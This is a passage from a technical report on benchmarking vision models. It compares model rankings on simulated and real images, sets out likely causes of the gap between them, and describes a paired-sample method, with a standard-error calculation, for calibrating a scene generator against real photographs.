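| Model | Simulated scenes | Real footage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.914 | 0.825 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 0.895 | 0.823 |
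| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 0.878 | 0.811 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 0.870 | 0.845 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.860 | 0.773 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.766 | 0.809 |

Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on simulated scenes. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort ranked first on real footage but only fourth on simulated scenes. The rank correlation across all 18 entries is still about 0.96 because the weakest models were far behind on both. A high correlation over a wide range of models can therefore hide differences in ranking among the best ones, which are usually the models people are choosing between.

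Some of these changes may come from how the results were measured. A simulation records the exact shapes, but for real footage the researchers compared the result with another model's estimate of the shapes. Each model also attempted each scene only once, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance.

### Where the gap comes from

The studies suggest four main causes, some of which make generated pictures harder and others easier.

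A model trained mostly on photographs may misread the smooth surfaces or artificial light in rendered images. BLEnD-Vis provides the cleanest evidence that picture quality matters, because its three sets differed only in their images. Perrault and colleagues tried to make rendering less of a problem by imitating phone cameras. In 15% of their frames the camera focuses on the wrong place, and in another 15% the simulated hand shakes. Their program also adds sensor noise, lens distortion and compression artifacts.

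Pictures are easier to interpret without clutter. In SalBench's grids, only the odd item stands out. An object in a photograph can stand out for several reasons at once, and the background has its own colours and shapes.

Ross and colleagues attributed the difficulty of their rendered scenes mainly to unusual object sizes and backgrounds. Their program shrank or enlarged objects to keep them from overlapping, which could make a rubber duck as large as a remote control. It also placed them on surfaces such as green marble and aluminium. They did not test this explanation, but a generator makes the test simple. The program could render the same scenes with objects at their true sizes, and then with ordinary floors, to show which change closes the gap.

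Image models can be biased in either direction. Mushkani noticed that the synthetic scenes sometimes showed idealised plazas with plenty of seating, unlike typical residential streets. Automatic filters also introduce bias. For example, Auto-Comp kept only the pictures that its image model drew correctly.

Real photographs from the web may be easier for a model that saw them in training, which would make generated pictures seem harder by comparison than they are. Ross and colleagues took new photographs to avoid this.

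### Calibrating a generator on a matched subset

A developer can estimate the gap for a particular generator by making real counterparts for a small part of its output. The chess experiment suggests how to do this:

1. Sample scenes from the generator, spread evenly over the factor under test, such as the number of objects.
2. Rebuild each scene from its scene record with real objects, and photograph it from the same angle.
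3. Ask every model the same questions about both versions, in the same words.
4. Compare the scores, the order of the models and the individual errors.

With pairs, the developer needs only the scenes on which a model was right in one version and wrong in the other. If a model was right only on the render in *b* of *n* pairs and right only on the photograph in *c*, the gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is approximately

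√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

Suppose *b* is 12 and *c* is 4 in 80 pairs. The gap is 10 points and the standard error is 4.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from almost 0 to almost 20 points. With 400 pairs and the same proportions, the interval would be about 6 to 14 points. Eighty scenes are enough to detect a gap like the older image model's in BLEnD-Vis, but not to rule out a gap of a few points.

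Developers can also test people on the same questions. If people do worse on the renders than on real images too, the renders are probably unclear, and the developer should improve them before drawing conclusions about the models.

The measured gap can be used to correct future scores only if it is similar for all models. In the invented example at the start of this section, every model scored about 19 points lower on photographs, so a fifth model with 75% on generated pictures should score about 56% on photographs. In SalBench, however, Qwen2-VL 72B scored 47 points higher on the grids than on the photographs, while LLaVA 1.6 7B scored 8 points lower, so no single correction would work for both.

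A developer can also adjust the generator to shrink the gap, for example by adding clutter or correcting object sizes. The adjusted generator then needs a check on pairs not used in the adjustment, because it may have been fitted to the quirks of one small sample. Perrault and colleagues took this precaution with a related problem, the rules by which their program decides whether a photograph is good enough to document a job. They adjusted the rules to people's judgments on 60% of the rated frames and looked at the other 40% only once, after finalizing the rules. On those frames, the program agreed with the majority of people 82% of the time, within the range of 76% to 92% for most individual raters.
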